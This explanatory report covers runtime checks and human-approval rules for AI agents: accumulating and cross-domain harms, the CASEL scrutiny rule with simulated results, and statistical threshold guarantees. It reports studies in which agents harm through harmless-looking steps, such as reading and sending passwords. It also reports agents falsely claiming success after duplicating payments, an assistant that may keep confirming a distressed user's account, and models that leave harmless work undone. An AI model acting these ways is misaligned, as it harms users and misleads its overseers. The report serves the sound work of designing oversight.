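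*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that many institutions depend on actions taking effort. People could always submit hundreds of comments, applications or filings, but few did because it took so much work. An agent can do it with little effort, and each submission may be acceptable. Srivastava's formula for loss from failures gives zero here, because nothing failed. Srivastava therefore treats harm from intended behaviour as a separate category that needs its own evidence.

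Effects on people can build up in the same way. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes an assistant that responds to a distressed user with sympathy and a plausible interpretation of events. Each reply is acceptable, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same account and learn which explanations the user accepts. The paper recommends tracking how users change over time, and cautions that a worrying pattern is a reason to investigate but does not prove harm.

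Some accumulated harms have a decisive step. If the company keeps three copies of its records on different drives, deleting the first two does little damage, but deleting the third destroys the records. A check can stop the third deletion if its description of the current state includes the earlier ones. It can't stop the reminders that way, because the sixtieth is no worse than the fifty-ninth.

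Hu and colleagues measured how often coding agents did harm through a series of steps that each looked harmless. This happened in 21% of runs on average, excluding runs in which the agent accomplished nothing useful. The rate was 8% in tasks about destroying files and 33% in tasks about unauthorised access, where an agent might read a password in one step and send it somewhere in another. Automatic rules, most of which matched individual commands or their direct effects, detected 70% of the harmful runs. A language model that read the whole run found the rest, some of which involved unsafe advice. Human reviewers agreed with 350 of the 360 model decisions they checked.

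Models may fail to connect separate pieces of information that reveal a hazard, even when they can recognise the combination as dangerous. In *SEAM* (2026), agents had to combine information from several screens to recognise a hazard. With the same screens, general-purpose models took the harmful action 16 to 81 percentage points less often when the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard. The leading commercial models did much less harm even without that sentence, but several also left much of the harmless work undone. A check could apply this finding by summarising what the agent has done and the information it has gathered, then forecasting the consequences of the next action with that summary in the prompt.

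Adding up the effects is a more direct remedy. The check can score all the agent's actions since the start of the month together, against an inaction baseline that starts then. But it has to forecast that baseline for a whole month, which is difficult. A limit of two reminders a month needs no forecast, and is better where people can tell in advance which effects will accumulate.

### Effects that cross between domains

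An action's effect in one domain can cause harm in another. Suppose the office agent moves the payroll folder while payroll is running. A check on file actions correctly predicts that no files will be lost. But the payroll program can no longer find its files, and it reports an error after paying half the staff. A check on payments allows the agent to restart the failed run, so those employees are paid twice. A check on messages then allows an accurate email asking them to return the extra money, which some have already spent.

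Each check could score perfectly on tests in its own domain, because none of those tests would include this sequence. The 87% catch rate in January excludes such harms. If moving a folder has a 2% chance of interrupting payroll, and an interrupted run has a 25% chance of leading to double payment, each move has a 0.5% chance of causing double payment. To calculate this, the check on file actions has to predict how a move will affect payments and how the agent will respond.

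*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied how often agents repeat actions by mistake, such as making a payment twice. The agents worked with simulated services for billing, email, social media posts, support tickets, databases and software releases. Some requests returned an error message or no answer, so the agent couldn't tell whether they had worked. When the agent could look up what had happened, the best models repeated an action by mistake in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the lookup showed nothing, and the same models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs.

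When looking it up didn't help, the tool's design mattered more than the choice of model. Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and ignore it. When Li let every service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. In the original setup, the billing service accepted keys and the email service did not, so the same agent could be safer with payments than with messages.

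Agents also reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. If the next check relies on that report, it starts from a false description of what happened. Lin and colleagues found related problems in tasks made up of several dependent actions. Agents reached an action with some requirement still unresolved in 12% to 80% of cases, depending on the agent and the type of task.

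A company can look for these connections before the agent starts, for example by listing which programs read from each folder and which payments depend on those programs. It should also test sequences that cross domains. Hu and colleagues found that harm spread beyond its immediate target in 25% of runs on tasks about changes designed to persist, such as scheduled jobs, but in only 0.1% of runs on tasks about destroying files, so testing only the destruction of files would have made the problem look negligible.

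### Choosing how closely to check each action

Checking every action as thoroughly as possible would be slow and would overwhelm the people who approve requests. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding how much scrutiny each action gets. The options are to run the action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify the request, ask a person for approval, or not act.

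CASEL estimates the probability p that the action is wrong and the consequence c if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A calibrated score supplies p. The consequence is a fixed severity for the tool, multiplied by a factor for scope, such as the number of records affected. Reversibility determines which options are available. Sandboxing is for changes that someone can undo or tools that offer a trial run, and approval is for actions that are hard or impossible to undo. CASEL then picks the available option m with the lowest cost:

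g_m·p·c + a·k_m + b·q_m

Here g_m is the share of the risk that remains with that option, k_m is the computing it requires, q_m is the burden it puts on people, and a and b are weights. Zhang and colleagues assumed that verification leaves 42% of the risk, a sandbox 15% and a person's approval 4%. The table applies their figures and nominal weights to three actions by the office agent, each with a 20% chance of being wrong.

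| Action | c | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | – | – |
| Move a folder | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.045** | – |
| Delete the only copy of a record | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.061** |

A gate that looked only at uncertainty would rank all three actions equally.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation without any real agents or tools. They ran it 20 times, with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions each time. 58% of actions only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Some tasks were harder than others, so errors tended to cluster within tasks. The rules used noisy estimates of p and c. All the rules in the table except "No check" used the same amount of computing. Severe harm means that at least one action with a consequence of 0.45 or more went wrong.

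| Rule | Tasks with severe harm | Average total harm | Tasks without any error | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 32.8% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Rank by uncertainty (p) | 14.8% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence (c) | 4.4% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Rank by the product (p × c) | 5.8% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.5% | 0.194 | 46.6% | 0% |
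| CASEL with a risk budget | 11.8% | 0.167 | 45.8% | 4.3% |

CASEL halved severe harm compared with ranking actions by uncertainty. Ranking them by the product of p and c prevented slightly more severe harm, but CASEL sent about 30% fewer actions to a person.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the "verification only" row that matching the intervention to an action's reversibility accounts for most of the gain. That version ignored reversibility, and severe harm more than doubled, but it also removed sandboxes and approval. Verifying every action, which took twice as much computing, also left severe harm at 15.5%, so choosing better which actions to verify could not have helped much. The comparison mainly shows the value of stronger interventions rather than of knowing which actions are reversible.

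The researchers assumed how effective those interventions were rather than measuring it. An approval step that leaves 4% of the risk requires a person who catches 96% of errors. When the interventions were half as effective as assumed, CASEL's rate of severe harm rose to 21.0%, compared with 24.3% for ranking by uncertainty. The simulation supports weighing consequences as well as uncertainty, but we can't use it to predict how much harm CASEL would prevent in a real company.

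### Why the risk budget failed

Expected harm adds up, so each task can be given a budget for it. CASEL's optional budget, however, increased severe harm from 7.0% to 11.8% of tasks with the same amount of computation. The budget added up p × c for the actions CASEL ran directly and, once the total reached a limit, sent further actions for more scrutiny. This extra scrutiny went to low-risk actions late in the task, which left less for dangerous actions elsewhere.

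The budget didn't reliably limit harm either. The limit holds only if each estimate is at least as high as the action's true expected harm. Calibrated estimates are right on average, but they are often too low for particular actions. Here they were too low for 54% of the actions run directly. With a budget of 0.04, those actions caused 10% more harm than the limit allowed. The budget also didn't count the harm that remained after verification, sandboxing or approval, which was about half the total harm.

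This result doesn't show that running totals are useless against small effects that add up. In the simulation, each error did a fixed amount of harm regardless of the agent's earlier actions, and actions that went as intended did none, so it included nothing like the sixty reminders. A company could still keep a running total of actual effects, such as the hours its employees spend reading the agent's emails, instead of estimated chances of error.

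### A threshold with a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also give a rule for deciding which actions are safe enough to run directly. Before collecting any data, the company chooses K possible thresholds for the risk score p × c. It then collects records of past actions and the losses they caused, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each threshold τ, let n be the number of recorded actions that would have run directly and R̂(τ) their average loss. The company may use the threshold if

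R̂(τ) + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ ε

where ε is the average loss it will accept. If the records are independent and come from the same distribution as the agent's future actions, then with probability at least 1 − δ every threshold that passes keeps the true average loss at or below ε. The square root is a safety margin for the chance that the sample was unusually lucky, and K appears in it because testing many thresholds gives luck more opportunities.

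In the simulation, with 40,000 records, 20 thresholds and δ = 0.1, the margin was about 0.010, twice the true average loss without any threshold (0.0048), so the rule couldn't certify a limit below 0.014. With 160,000 records, it could certify 0.009 every time. The true loss never exceeded the certified limit. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so a margin of 0.001 would take about 2.6 million records of actions run directly.

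Actions from the same task, like several versions of one test scenario, are not independent records, and the guarantee fails if the company treats them as independent. Suppose the office agent wrongly believes that the nightly backup works and deletes 20 folders as a result. The records then contain 20 losses from one mistake. In the extreme case where all 20 actions in a task always have the same result, 40,000 records contain as much information as 2,000 independent ones, and the margin should be more than four times as large. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept one randomly chosen action from each task. With this method, an office agent would have to complete 40,000 tasks to supply 40,000 records.

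Even a valid threshold limits only the average loss over all the actions it lets through. Suppose 5% of those actions involve influencing people and average a loss of 0.06, while the rest average 0.005. The overall average is about 0.008, which meets a limit of 0.014. If the share that involves influencing people grows to half, the overall average rises to about 0.033 and the guarantee no longer applies, because the old records don't represent the new work.

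Zhang and colleagues say that rules like theirs need recalibrating for each domain. They cite RAGScope, a check on answers that language models base on retrieved documents. It transferred poorly between sources but recovered after 100 to 200 labelled examples from the new source. That many examples may make a check useful again, but with 200 records and the same settings, the margin in the threshold rule is at least 0.115, so the company still couldn't certify a low rate of harm.
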